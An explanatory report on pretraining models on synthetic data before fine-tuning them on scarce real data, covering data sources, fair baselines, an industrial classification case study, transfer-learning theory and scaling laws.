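# Pretraining on Synthetic Data and Fine-Tuning on Scarce Real Data: When It Helps

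## What is two-phase training on synthetic and then real data, and what should it be compared with?

Two-phase training is a way to build a machine-learning model when real examples are scarce. The model first trains on plentiful synthetic data, produced by a program, a simulator or another trained model, and then continues training on a small set of examples recorded from the world. Engineers use it where real data are expensive to collect or label, as with medical scans, robot movements or parts on a factory line.

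Labelling is often the larger expense. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, gives the example of image segmentation, in which every pixel must be labelled with the object it belongs to. Human annotators drew rough polygons around the dogs, people and other objects in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and Nikolenko guesses that correcting them all by hand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A graphics program that renders a dog already records which pixels the dog covers, so every image comes with perfect labels at no extra cost. The drawback is that rendered images differ from real photographs.

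### The procedure

A neural network turns an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the name of a product) by way of millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Initialisation is the choice of their values before training starts, and by default those values are random. The loss, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it, measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps:

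w ← w − γg

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and γ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

The goal of training is a model that does well on the target distribution, which is the real inputs and correct outputs on which people will judge it, each appearing as often as it does in use. Any data set is only a sample from a distribution, so a network can reach a low loss on its training examples by fitting their chance features and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and the risk grows as the examples get fewer. The usual guard is to hold back some real examples and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise.

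With those terms, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Generate a large synthetic data set with labels.
2. Pretrain: start from initial weights and run gradient descent on the synthetic data.
3. Carry the weights over. If the synthetic task had a different set of answers from the real one, discard the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and put a new one with random weights in its place.
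4. Fine-tune: continue gradient descent on real data only.
5. Test on real examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

The learning rate in step 4 is usually small, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a rate ten times higher for the new output layer, which is trained from scratch. Some practitioners also freeze the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and train only the later ones.

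The starting point matters even though the real data come last, because sixty photographs are too few to determine millions of weights. Countless settings of the weights fit the photographs equally well, and gradient descent tends to end at one near where it began, especially with a small learning rate and early stopping. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes pretraining as a learned inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from earlier data rather than from the designer. Fine-tuning on real data therefore has little to change if the synthetic phase ends near a good solution, but has to undo some of that training if it ends near a bad one. For linear regression, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) gives an exact condition for when the synthetic start is better.

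The domain gap is any difference between the synthetic and the target distribution. The inputs can differ, for example when synthetic images have shadows that are too clean or backgrounds that are too empty. The gap can also include label mismatch, where the same input has different correct outputs in the two distributions.

### Where the synthetic data come from

Simulators and renderers build a scene or a physical process from explicit rules. Laufer, Mairhöfer and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Pose Assessment Using a CT-Based Framework for Synthetic Data Generation*, wanted a network to judge from depth-camera images whether an ankle was positioned correctly for a usable X-ray. Training required bad poses as well as good ones, but X-raying volunteers in deliberately bad poses is hard to justify. So the team extracted 17 ankle joints from ten existing CT scans, rotated each through 90 degrees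 in half-degree steps, and simulated both the depth image and the X-ray for all 3,077 poses. Four radiologists then graded the simulated X-rays. Simulated data tend to be wrong about whatever the rules leave out. The team's recordings of living people, for example, contained small movements, camera noise and missing points, and the positions of the camera and detector varied from one person to the next. A network may also learn a synthetic artefact, which is a regularity of the simulation that does not hold in the target distribution.

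Abstract procedural generators don't try to resemble real data. A short program draws fractals, composes random curves or arranges symbols by an invented grammar, and the label comes from the program's settings, such as which formula drew the fractal. The domain gap is then about as wide as it can be, and the output layer has to be discarded because its outputs have no meaning in the real task. Anything that carries over must be more general, such as sensitivity to edges or repetition.

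Generative models learn from real data to produce imitations of it. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion with 68,000 pairs of chest X-rays and radiology reports, then produced 565,154 synthetic X-rays from written prompts. The prompt supplies the label, so the label is wrong if the image doesn't show what the prompt describes. To check for this, the team tested classifiers trained on real X-rays and measured their AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The classifiers scored 0.88 on real images and 0.81 on synthetic ones. Gaps in a generator's training data also affect its output. The team discarded 9.4% of its prompts after repeated failures, nearly all because the image did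 not match the requested race or ethnicity. It attributes this partly to the real X-rays' uneven coverage of those groups.

A teacher is a trained but imperfect model that labels unlabelled real inputs, so only the labels are synthetic. If those inputs come from the target distribution, the domain gap consists entirely of label mismatch. Li and Zou analyse this case, assuming that real outputs and the teacher's outputs follow different linear rules. The difference between the rules measures how wrong the teacher is. The teacher's errors are systematic, so they don't average out as it labels more data.

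Real projects often combine these sources. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) uses synthetic images in which a separate pose model marks people's joints, and it does not audit that model's errors. Nikolenko distinguishes all of this from data augmentation, which flips, crops or recolours real examples, but admits that the line is blurry.

### A short history

Vision researchers used synthetic images long before deep learning, at first mostly to evaluate programs. Nikolenko traces the practice to work in the late 1980s on optical flow, the apparent motion of each point between two frames of a video. Optical flow is nearly impossible to label by hand, and sensors that measure it directly are difficult to build. In 1999, Freeman and colleagues made a synthetic world of images for training as well as evaluation.

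At the time, deep networks needed far more data than anyone could label. In 2015 Dosovitskiy and colleagues released Flying Chairs, a set of about 22,000 pairs of frames in which computer-modelled chairs move across real backgrounds, and trained an optical-flow network on it. The scenes look absurd, but the training worked. Mayer and colleagues later compared such data sets and concluded that low-level tasks like optical flow don't need realistic scenes, though imitating a particular camera's flaws, such as lens distortion and blur, did improve results on real images.

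Synthetic datasets of street scenes came next. *Mixing Real and Synthetic Data to Enhance Neural Network Training* (Seib, Lange and Wirtz, 2020) reviews the main collections of that period: SYNTHIA, a virtual city in four seasons; Virtual KITTI, a digital copy of real street recordings; and several sets of frames captured from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Robotics researchers similarly used physics simulators in place of physical robots, which are slow and can break. Nikolenko's 2019 survey covers simulators for robots and autonomous flight, as well as methods for transferring what a controller has learned in simulation to a physical robot.

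The Virtual KITTI paper also included an early form of the relevant comparison, between two-phase training and training on real data alone. For car detection, training on real images alone beat training on synthetic images alone by a wide margin. Training on synthetic images and then real ones beat training on real images alone by a smaller margin.

### What a fair test compares

Two-phase training should at least be compared with a real-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same real data without the synthetic phase. If two-phase training performs worse than this baseline, the result is negative transfer.

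Comparing the two-phase model with one trained only on synthetic data shows how much the fine-tuning added. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) also uses the synthetic-only model to measure the domain gap, by subtracting its score from that of a model trained only on real data. This works when real data are plentiful, but when they are scarce, the real-only model scores poorly for lack of examples, and the difference can even be negative.

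Mixed training, which roboticists call co-training, draws on synthetic and real examples together throughout a single run. It uses the same data as two-phase training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the order. Early results differ. Two-phase training did better in ten of twelve comparisons in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025), but in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training* it did better only at high proportions of synthetic data.

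Two-phase training should also be compared with fine-tuning a model that somebody else has already pretrained on real data. In vision, this usually means starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Anyone can download these weights for free, so a synthetic phase that beats random initial weights but not ImageNet weights saves no work. The ImageNet baseline isn't always strong, but one can't know that without running it. Laufer and colleagues found an average error of 0.31 on their three-point quality scale when starting from ImageNet weights, compared with 0.28 from random weights and 0.22 from the best synthetic ones. Few studies are as complete as that of Moroianu and colleagues, which compared real-only, synthetic-only, mixed and two-phase training, and used ImageNet weights as the start for the real-only baseline.

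Even with the right baselines, a comparison is fair only if the runs are otherwise alike, including in how much real data they use. A generative model makes that amount harder to count. When Moroianu and colleagues fine-tune on a small fraction of their real X-rays, the synthetic images still carry information from the 68,000 real ones used to train the generator. Their result therefore applies to a hospital that downloads the generator, but would mislead a hospital that has only the small fraction of real X-rays.

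Training length can also skew the comparison, though less obviously. Researchers often fix the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, for every run, so a bigger set means more updates to the weights. The *Real-Calibrated* study acknowledges this about its own comparison. In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), one model trains on 50 real images and another on the same 50 plus 5,000 synthetic ones, with identical batch size, epochs and learning rate and no separate tuning. The second gets about 101 times as many updates. The same settings may suit one run and leave another undertrained. Tuning the length and learning rate separately for each run is fairer, using held-back real data that count towards the real-data budget.

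Scores also depend on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed alone can move a score by several points. In Laufer and colleagues' ImageNet-start runs, accuracy averaged 77.4% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. They trained every variant with ten seeds, gave each the same 200,000 steps on the real data, and found that the synthetic phase cut the average error by 0.060 compared with a random start (p = 0.0049). The test was careful, but it did not include a mixed run. It also could not show how much the result depends on the choice of patients, because the real images in that experiment came from just two anatomical preparations of lower legs. On 18 living volunteers the reduction was almost the same, 0.062, but the team had picked the synthetic variant that did best on those same volunteers.

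### The industrial object classification study

A small case shows how much the baseline matters. In *Synthetic Data for Object Classification in Industrial Applications*, Baaz, Yonan and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell apart five devices made by the Swedish firm HMS Networks. They used the firm's design files to render 2,000 images of each device in the game engine Unity, at 16 milliseconds an image. They also took 96 real photographs of each device for training and 30 against cluttered backgrounds for testing. Every network started from freely downloadable ImageNet weights, so each result already includes the effect of that pretraining.

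On the 150 test photographs, the best real-data model scored 83.3%, the synthetic-only model 76.0%, and the synthetic model after fine-tuning 80.7%. On a second test set, the real-data model and the fine-tuned model tied at 87.3%, and the synthetic-only model scored 84.7%. Compared with the real-data model, pretraining on rendered images did not improve accuracy on either test set.

But the two leading models did not have the same real data. The real-data model had 96 photographs per device, of which about 77 went into training and the rest into deciding when to stop. The fine-tuned model that scored 80.7% had 48. Baaz and colleagues also trained both kinds of model at four sizes of real data set, and at equal sizes the picture on the first test set reverses:

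| Real photographs per device | Real data only | Synthetic, then real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62.0% | 79.3% | +17.3 points |
| 24 | 72.7% | 80.0% | +7.3 points |
| 48 | 73.3% | 80.7% | +7.4 points |
| 96 | 72.7% | 79.3% | +6.6 points |

Two-phase training performs best at every dataset size, and its lead is largest when there are the fewest photographs. It scores 3.3 to 4.7 points higher than the synthetic-only model, and twelve photographs per device are enough to achieve most of that gain.

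In the bottom row, the real-only model trained on 96 photographs scores 72.7%, while the model that scored 83.3% was trained on the same 96. The higher score comes from an experiment with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Six levels of dropout gave scores between 43.3% and 83.3%. The best was no dropout, and the next level up scored 60.7%. Baaz and colleagues suggest that such a small final layer doesn't need dropout. But jumps that large between neighbouring settings look at least as much like chance variation between single runs, and the study reports no repeated seeds. The 10.6-point gap between the two real-only runs is larger than the advantage of two-phase training at every size except twelve photographs.

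The test results don't settle the question either. On 150 photographs, 83.3% against 80.7% is a difference of four photographs, and each score has a sampling error of about three points. The second test set is the same photographs cropped tightly around the device, so the tie there is not independent evidence. The team also picked settings by their scores on the test photographs, which favors the real-data models because more settings were tried on them.

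Baaz and colleagues base their own case on the models' confidence. The fine-tuned model was at least 70% confident on 107 of the 150 cropped photographs and was right on 96.3% of those. The real-data model reached that confidence on 89 and was right on 97.8%. The fine-tuned model therefore gave about 103 confident correct answers, compared with 87 for the real-data model. This difference would be useful on a sorting line where a person handles the doubtful cases, if it holds with other random seeds.

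They didn't train a model on mixed data, reasoning that 2,000 rendered images per device might outweigh 96 photographs. Fixing the ratio in each batch avoids that problem. SYNTHIA's mixed runs, for example, used four synthetic and six real images in every batch of ten. Without a mixed run for comparison, nobody can tell whether the rendered images needed a separate training phase.

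## In theory, when does a synthetic phase give a better starting point?

Experiments can show whether a synthetic phase helped in one case, but they rarely show why. Theorists have worked out the reasons in models simple enough to analyse completely. They usually call this transfer learning from a source distribution, here the synthetic data, to a target distribution.

### A bound for models that have seen no real labels

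The best-known result concerns a model that has learned from the source alone. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that has learned from the email of existing users and must now work for a new one. They proved that for any yes-or-no classifier,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

plus a small allowance for estimating d from a finite sample. The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it trained on. Training makes it small, and anyone with labelled source data can measure it.

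The divergence, d, measures how much the synthetic and real inputs differ in ways that can change the output of classifiers of the type in use. Any two such classifiers disagree with each other at some rate on synthetic inputs and at some rate on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Estimating d requires no task labels. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence.

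The joint error, λ, is the lowest total that a single classifier can achieve when its error rates on the two distributions are added together. Label mismatch makes λ large, because no classifier can be right on both distributions if the same email counts as spam in one and not in the other.

The proof compares a classifier with h*, the best joint classifier. The classifier's error on real data is at most h*'s error there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on synthetic data, which can't exceed the sum of their errors on that data, because they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 10% and a joint error of 3%, the target error can't exceed 15%.

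Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, training classifiers on reviews of one type of product and testing them on clothing reviews. The classifiers made more errors when their training reviews were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews, as the bound would suggest.

But this doesn't settle whether two-phase training is worthwhile, partly because the bound can be far too pessimistic. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example in which the correct answer is "yes" for every number above 0.5. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the target inputs between 0 and 1. A learner with enough source examples finds the threshold at 0.5 and makes almost no mistakes on the target. Yet a divergence closely related to d is 0.25, which would suggest that a quarter of the answers could stay wrong however much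 source data there is.

The joint error λ is also a problem, because estimating it requires labelled real data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of that data wouldn't need the source data.

More importantly, the bound limits a classifier's target error but doesn't show whether the classifier beats a real-only baseline. It still holds after fine-tuning but isn't much use there, because fine-tuning may well raise the error on synthetic data, and therefore the bound, while lowering the target error.

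Ben-David and colleagues also considered training with some labelled target examples, by minimising a weighted sum of the source and target errors. Under their bound, the best weight for the source error falls to zero once there are enough target examples, which for the review classifier is about 3,130, even with unlimited source data. Their method uses the source examples throughout training, whereas two-phase training uses them only to set the parameters from which the real phase starts. An analysis of two-phase training therefore has to include how the real phase changes those parameters.

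### Two-phase training in linear regression

Li and Zou study this for linear regression, where the model predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Real outputs follow θ·x plus noise. The teacher's synthetic outputs follow (θ + δ)·x plus noise, so δ is the label mismatch. The inputs come from the same distribution in both phases. The model takes one gradient step per example, first on M synthetic examples and then on N real ones, and never sees an example twice.

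They measure the excess risk, which is the expected loss on real data beyond what the true rule θ would incur. It depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Photographs might differ a great deal in brightness and very little in some faint texture. A wrong weight on brightness is costly, and the training examples soon correct it. A wrong weight on the texture costs little but takes a long time to correct. The variance of the inputs along a direction is also the curvature of the loss along it, and the excess risk is

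½ × the sum over directions of (curvature × squared error in the weight)

After real-only training, this risk consists of bias, which is what remains of the initial error w₀ − θ, and variance, which comes from noise in the real labels. With a synthetic phase, Li and Zou's upper bound on the bias instead contains what remains of the mismatch δ, plus the error that the synthetic phase left on its own task, which vanishes as M grows. A good teacher is closer to θ than the initial weights w₀ were, so the bias is lower.

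The variance is still on the order of D/N, where D is the number of directions that N examples are enough to learn. The noise in the real labels enters during the real phase, and a better starting point doesn't reduce that noise.

The real phase also gradually removes the teacher's errors. If both data sets grow in a fixed proportion, the excess risk goes to zero despite the mismatch, whereas Li and Zou show that mixed training leaves a permanent error. They restart the learning rate at its initial value for the real phase, which reduces the effect of δ faster. The effect still shrinks without the restart, but more slowly.

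### The exact condition

A lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower risk, so Li and Zou also derive an exact condition. Let e = w − θ be the current error in the weights. A gradient step on a real example x, whose label contains noise ξ, changes it to

e ← (I − γxxᵀ)e + γξx

The part in brackets shrinks the error along x. The other part comes from the label noise and doesn't depend on e. If a two-phase run and a real-only run use the same N real examples, in the same order and with the same learning rates, the noise has the same effect on both. Their expected risks then differ only because of what remains of their starting errors.

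Multiplying the N shrinking factors together gives a matrix Φ, which turns a starting error into what is left of it after the real phase. Li and Zou then define

K_N = E[ΦᵀHΦ]

where H is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which contains the curvatures. For any starting error u, the number uᵀK_N u is twice the excess risk that u still causes after N real updates. K_N therefore measures which errors survive. If the real data quickly correct a direction, it has almost no weight in K_N, and it hardly matters whether the synthetic phase got it right.

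Two-phase training beats the real-only baseline if and only if

(m − θ)ᵀK_N(m − θ) + tr(K_N C) < (w₀ − θ)ᵀK_N(w₀ − θ)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the weights at the end of the synthetic phase, taken over random draws of the synthetic data set. The term with m measures the systematic error from label mismatch and stopping the synthetic phase early. The term with C measures the random error from using a finite, noisy synthetic set (tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The right side is the surviving error of the real-only run.

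The condition applies whether w₀ is random or pretrained, for example on ImageNet. The better the pretrained weights are, the harder it is for a synthetic phase to improve on them.

### One weight

Li and Zou work out the case of a single weight, with inputs that are +1 or −1 at random. If the learning rate at synthetic step s is 1/s, the synthetic phase amounts to taking an average. The first example overwrites w₀, and after M examples the weight equals θ + δ plus the average of M noise terms. Its expected squared distance from θ is δ² + σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the synthetic labels. Pretraining therefore helps exactly when

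δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

Suppose the initial error is 1 and σ² is 3. A mismatch of 0.5 leaves 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for the noise term, so pretraining needs more than 3/0.75 = 4 synthetic examples to help. A mismatch of 0.9 leaves 0.19, so pretraining needs at least 16. With a mismatch of 1.1, no amount of synthetic data is enough, because the teacher's rule is further from the truth than the initial weight is.

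The real phase then multiplies both starting errors by the same factor, so here it can make the benefit of the synthetic phase negligible but can't turn it into harm. With a mismatch of 0.5 and 20 synthetic examples, the left side is 0.40, which makes the expected risk 0.30 lower than the baseline's before any real training. Twenty real steps at a learning rate of 0.1 reduce that advantage to about 0.004.

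### Two directions, and a reversal

It can when there is more than one direction. The following example is this report's own, not Li and Zou's. Let the curvature be 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a shallow one. The steep and shallow errors are (1, 1) when training starts from scratch and (0.1, 5) after pretraining, so the synthetic phase cut the steep error by 90% but made the shallow error five times larger. The real data are noiseless, and each step uses the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.5. A step then multiplies the steep error by 0.5 and the shallow error by 0.995.

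| Real-data steps | Excess risk from scratch | Excess risk after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.102 |

Before training on real data, the pretrained model's risk is about four times lower than the other model's, but after 20 steps it is 25 times higher. The pretrained model starts with less error in the steep direction, where training on real data removes error within a few steps anyway, and more error in the shallow direction, where 20 steps remove less than a tenth of it. The pretrained model needs 317 steps to reach the risk that the other model reaches in five.

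Pretraining can also raise the risk before real training but lower it afterwards. If pretraining had left errors of (5, 0.1), the initial risk would be 12.5, about 25 times that of starting from scratch. After 20 steps of real training, it would be 0.00004, a hundred times lower than from scratch. So a model's score before fine-tuning can overstate or understate its value as a starting point. The same synthetic phase can also help when there is very little real data and hurt when there is more, and experimenters have seen this crossover in real networks.

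### Varying the quality and quantity of synthetic data

Li and Zou run their simulations with 5,000 directions of steadily falling curvature and five random seeds. They control the teacher's quality by choosing where its errors lie. A good teacher's errors are mostly in high-curvature directions, while a poor teacher's extend far into the low-curvature ones.

Two-phase training kept improving with more data at every level of quality, and better teachers gave a lower final risk. Li and Zou then fixed the amount of real data and kept adding synthetic data. This helped when the teacher was good, but with a poor teacher it could eventually raise the risk above that of training on real data alone. Noisy synthetic labels also narrowed the range of teachers that helped.

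The one-weight formula can't reproduce the harm from extra synthetic data, because in that formula a single synthetic example already erases the initial weight. The harm probably arises because a long synthetic phase pulls the weights in shallow directions towards the teacher's wrong values, while a short one barely moves them. Errors in these directions take the longest to correct with real data.

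Li and Zou found a similar pattern in a small language model with 16 million parameters. They used DistilGPT-2, an older small language model, to write three synthetic corpora, and varied the quality mainly by changing the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each next word. The temperature was 0.9 for the best corpus, 1.5 for the middle one and 4.0 for the worst. The 16-million-parameter model trained on 25 to 200 million synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words), then on up to 50 million real ones from Wikipedia articles. Starting with the best corpus always gave a lower loss on real text than training on real data alone, and larger amounts lowered the loss further. The middle corpus gave a smaller gain, and only with larger amounts. The worst corpus did harm that the real phase did not undo.

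This supports the theory's main prediction in a setting where its assumptions don't hold. The synthetic text differs from Wikipedia both in its inputs and in which word follows them. DistilGPT-2 had also learned from a large body of real web text, so part of the gain may come from knowledge the student acquired indirectly from that text.

### When the inputs differ

A simulator often has the opposite fault to a teacher, with correct labels but images that don't look real or that show common situations too rarely. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have a different distribution but the rule from input to output is the same. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) analysed it for the same one-pass training in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*.

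Without label mismatch, a model would eventually learn the true rule from unlimited synthetic data. Wu and colleagues proved that on the order of N² synthetic examples do as well as N real ones, provided the synthetic inputs vary strongly in the directions that matter for the real inputs. A million synthetic examples might therefore replace a thousand real ones. With fine-tuning, the synthetic data no longer have to cover the directions in which the real inputs vary most, because a few real examples are enough to learn those.

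In one of their examples, the two kinds of data complement each other. The true rule depends on two directions, A and B. Real inputs vary strongly in A and weakly in many other directions, including B. Synthetic inputs vary strongly in B and hardly at all in A. A model trained only on synthetic data therefore takes a very long time to learn A. A model trained only on real data learns A quickly, but has to pick out B from the noise in all the other weak directions. With two-phase training, the model learns B from synthetic data, then learns A in a short real phase with a low learning rate, without disturbing the rest.

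Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data with synthetic examples alone and about 32 times as much with real examples alone, but only 10 times as much of each with both phases. The low learning rate helps because it keeps the noise in the real labels from spreading into the weak directions, and it works only because the model has already learned B in the synthetic phase. A synthetic phase can therefore reduce the variance indirectly, by making a lower learning rate workable, although it doesn't reduce the variance at a given rate.

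They also ran simulations in 200 dimensions with 5,000 synthetic examples, and made the synthetic inputs less and less like the real ones by reversing the order of the 5, 10 or 20 largest variances in the synthetic set. With 5 reversed, the synthetic phase alone matched training on real data. With 10, it did clearly worse, but a small amount of fine-tuning closed the gap. With 20, the fine-tuned model needed nearly as many real examples as a model trained from scratch.

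Hanneke and Kpotufe approach the exchange rate through classification. They define a transfer exponent, ρ, by how well a low source error guarantees a low target error. It is the smallest number for which

(target error)^ρ ≤ constant × source error

holds for every classifier in the class, counting only error beyond the best achievable. If the two sets of labels are equally noisy, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. With ρ = 2, then, 10,000 synthetic examples are worth about 100 real ones, which resembles the N² result, and with ρ = 4 they are worth only 10.

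Unlike a distance, ρ depends on the direction of transfer, so training on simulated data may help a model with real data more than training on real data would help it with simulated data. ρ can also be below 1, which means a source example is more useful than a target example. This happens if the source has cleaner labels or more examples close to the boundary between the classes. In principle, the designer of a simulator can arrange both.

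Hanneke and Kpotufe also proved that in the worst case, up to constant factors, no method that uses both data sets does better than ignoring the less informative one. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' example because the worst case is taken over all problems with a given ρ, including those in which the two data sets provide the same information. Wu and colleagues calculated the result for one problem, in which each data set provides information the other lacks. A large synthetic set therefore guarantees little by itself. The gain from combining it with real data depends on whether it covers what a model learns slowly from the real data.

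If the best classifier for the source isn't the best for the target, the source-trained classifier's guarantee includes an extra error that more source data can't remove. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore compare this classifier on the real examples with one trained on those examples alone, and keep the source-trained one unless it is clearly worse. The later paper *Help Me Help You* (2024) likewise treats protection against negative transfer as a by-product of methods that adapt to how useful the source is. It also notes that its analysis doesn't capture the benefit of an underlying representation that the two tasks may share.

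### When the phases share features

In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) studied how a network's internal features carry over from one task to the next. They used deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Such a network can represent only linear rules, but its hidden layers (all those before the output layer) still learn which directions of the input to pass on.

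They assume unlimited source data, the same inputs in both phases and equal curvature in every direction. They also scale both rules to length 1. The similarity between the rules then depends only on c, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. After pretraining from very small initial weights, the hidden layers keep only the direction that the source rule uses.

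If the user then freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the output layer, the network can't represent the rest of the target rule. An error of 1 − c² remains no matter how many real examples there are. Fine-tuning all the weights avoids that limit. With n real examples and d input dimensions, and n below d, it lowers the expected error compared with training from scratch by

(1 − n/d)(2c − 1)

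So it helps if c is above ½ and hurts if c is below ½. The formulas give these errors for noiseless real data and c = 0.8:

| Real examples per dimension (n/d) | From scratch | Frozen features | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Frozen features help a lot when there are few real examples, but they hurt once n/d exceeds c², which is 0.64 here. Fine-tuning helps until n reaches d and then makes no difference, because the real data then determine every weight regardless of the starting point.

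The threshold of ½ agrees with Li and Zou's condition. If two rules of length 1 have cosine c, the mismatch between them, measured as squared distance, is 2 − 2c. A network that starts near zero has an initial error of about 1, measured the same way from the target rule. The mismatch is smaller than the initial error exactly when c is above ½. The factor 1 − n/d also has a counterpart in K_N, because it is the share of the initial error that n real examples leave unchanged.

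Tahir and colleagues also found a case in which pretraining only appears to help. If the real labels are noisy and n is close to d, a network trained from scratch fits the noise and its error becomes very large, so even pretraining on an unrelated rule gives a lower error. The advantage disappeared in simulations when they gave the baseline ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights. An experimenter who compares two-phase training with a badly regularised baseline could therefore wrongly conclude that pretraining helps.

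They also proved that common distances between datasets need not predict whether transfer works. In their setting, the inputs are identical, so the divergence in the Ben-David bound is zero whether pretraining helps or hurts.

To see how far this holds for nonlinear networks, Tahir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a source task that lacked some of the target task's features, then tested transfer only with the learned features frozen. The theory predicted roughly how many real examples training from scratch would need to outperform transfer, and the prediction became more accurate as the number of examples grew. In further experiments, they could eliminate negative transfer by adjusting how strongly the network adapted its features to the source task. This suggests that a synthetic phase can specialise a network too much, even if the synthetic task is reasonable.

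### What these models leave out

Most synthetic data differ from real data in both their inputs and their labeling rule. Li and Zou assume shared inputs, and Wu and colleagues assume a shared rule, so neither analysis covers the combination. This gap matters because the two differences can make each other worse. If a teacher's mistakes lie in a direction that is exaggerated in the synthetic inputs and barely present in the real ones, the model will learn the mistakes thoroughly in the synthetic phase and unlearn them slowly in the real phase.

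In linear regression, the curvatures depend only on the inputs, so K_N is the same for both runs. In a neural network, they also depend on the weights, so a synthetic phase changes both the initial error and how quickly real data correct it. This could help two-phase training if pretraining has built features that make the real task easier to learn, or hurt it if pretraining has made the network harder to change. K_N is still a useful way to think about such a network, but computing it from the inputs is not enough to determine whether a synthetic phase will help.

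The exact condition also assumes that the real phase is identical from both starting points, whereas a practitioner would tune the learning rate for each. A synthetic phase that fails Li and Zou's test at one learning rate might still be worthwhile at a lower one.

Finally, one pass over sixty photographs, with one photograph per step, is only sixty updates. People who fine-tune on so little data usually go through it dozens of times, and by the second pass the weights already depend on the noise in the labels being reused. Li and Zou's proof requires fresh examples at every step. Tahir and colleagues allow training to continue on the same examples until it converges, but they assume equal curvature in every direction, so the real phase has no shallow directions to learn more slowly. Fine-tuning a real network falls between these two cases because it reuses its examples but usually stops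 before the slow directions have converged.

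## How does the gain change with the amounts of synthetic and real data?

Li and Zou's condition compares two starting points for a real data set of a given size. Anyone planning a project also wants to know how much ten times as many rendered images would help, or another fifty photographs. Researchers approach such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to measured errors, for how the error falls as the data grow. For synthetic pretraining, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, proposed

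L(n, s) = d(g + n^−a)s^−b

L is the error on real test data after pretraining on n synthetic examples and fine-tuning on s real ones. The other letters are constants that must be estimated from experiments. The exponents a and b determine how fast each kind of data lowers the error, g determines how much error would remain with unlimited synthetic data, and d sets the overall scale.

### Deriving the formula

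The team started with a small experiment, in which they pretrained an image network on a rendered classification task and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. On logarithmic axes, the error fell along a straight line as s grew, whatever n was. As n grew, the error fell at first and then levelled off. They turned these observations into three requirements:

1. With unlimited real data, the error goes to zero. (This leaves out irreducible error, which even the best possible model makes because the labels are noisy.)
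2. With unlimited synthetic data and a fixed real set, the error settles at a constant.
3. With no synthetic data, the error is Bs^−b for some constant B, as in ordinary training.

A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, and its steepness is the exponent b. If synthetic data lower the line without changing its slope, then n affects only the constant in front, so L = B(n)s^−b. This form also meets the first requirement. To meet the second, B(n) has to fall towards a floor as n grows, and d(g + n^−a) is a simple function that does so.

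Other formulas could also meet the requirements. Synthetic data might change the line's slope as well as lower it, and B(n) might fall in some other way. The formula is an informed guess, and the case for it depends on how well it fits.

For an example, take d = 1, g = 0.1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25.

| Synthetic examples | Error with 10,000 real examples | Error with 160,000 real examples |
|---|---|---|
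| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,600 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.0055 |
| unlimited | 0.010 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 real examples, increasing the number of synthetic examples from 100 to 10,000 removes almost half of the error. Another hundredfold increase would remove only 8% of what is left. More synthetic data can't reduce the error below the transfer gap, dgs^−b, which is 0.010 here.

### Why the error levels off, and why the effects multiply

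As the number of synthetic examples grows, the pretrained weights converge to the best solution to the synthetic task, and after that more examples change nothing. The distance between that solution and the best solution to the real task remains, like the mismatch δ in Li and Zou's analysis, and only real data can reduce it.

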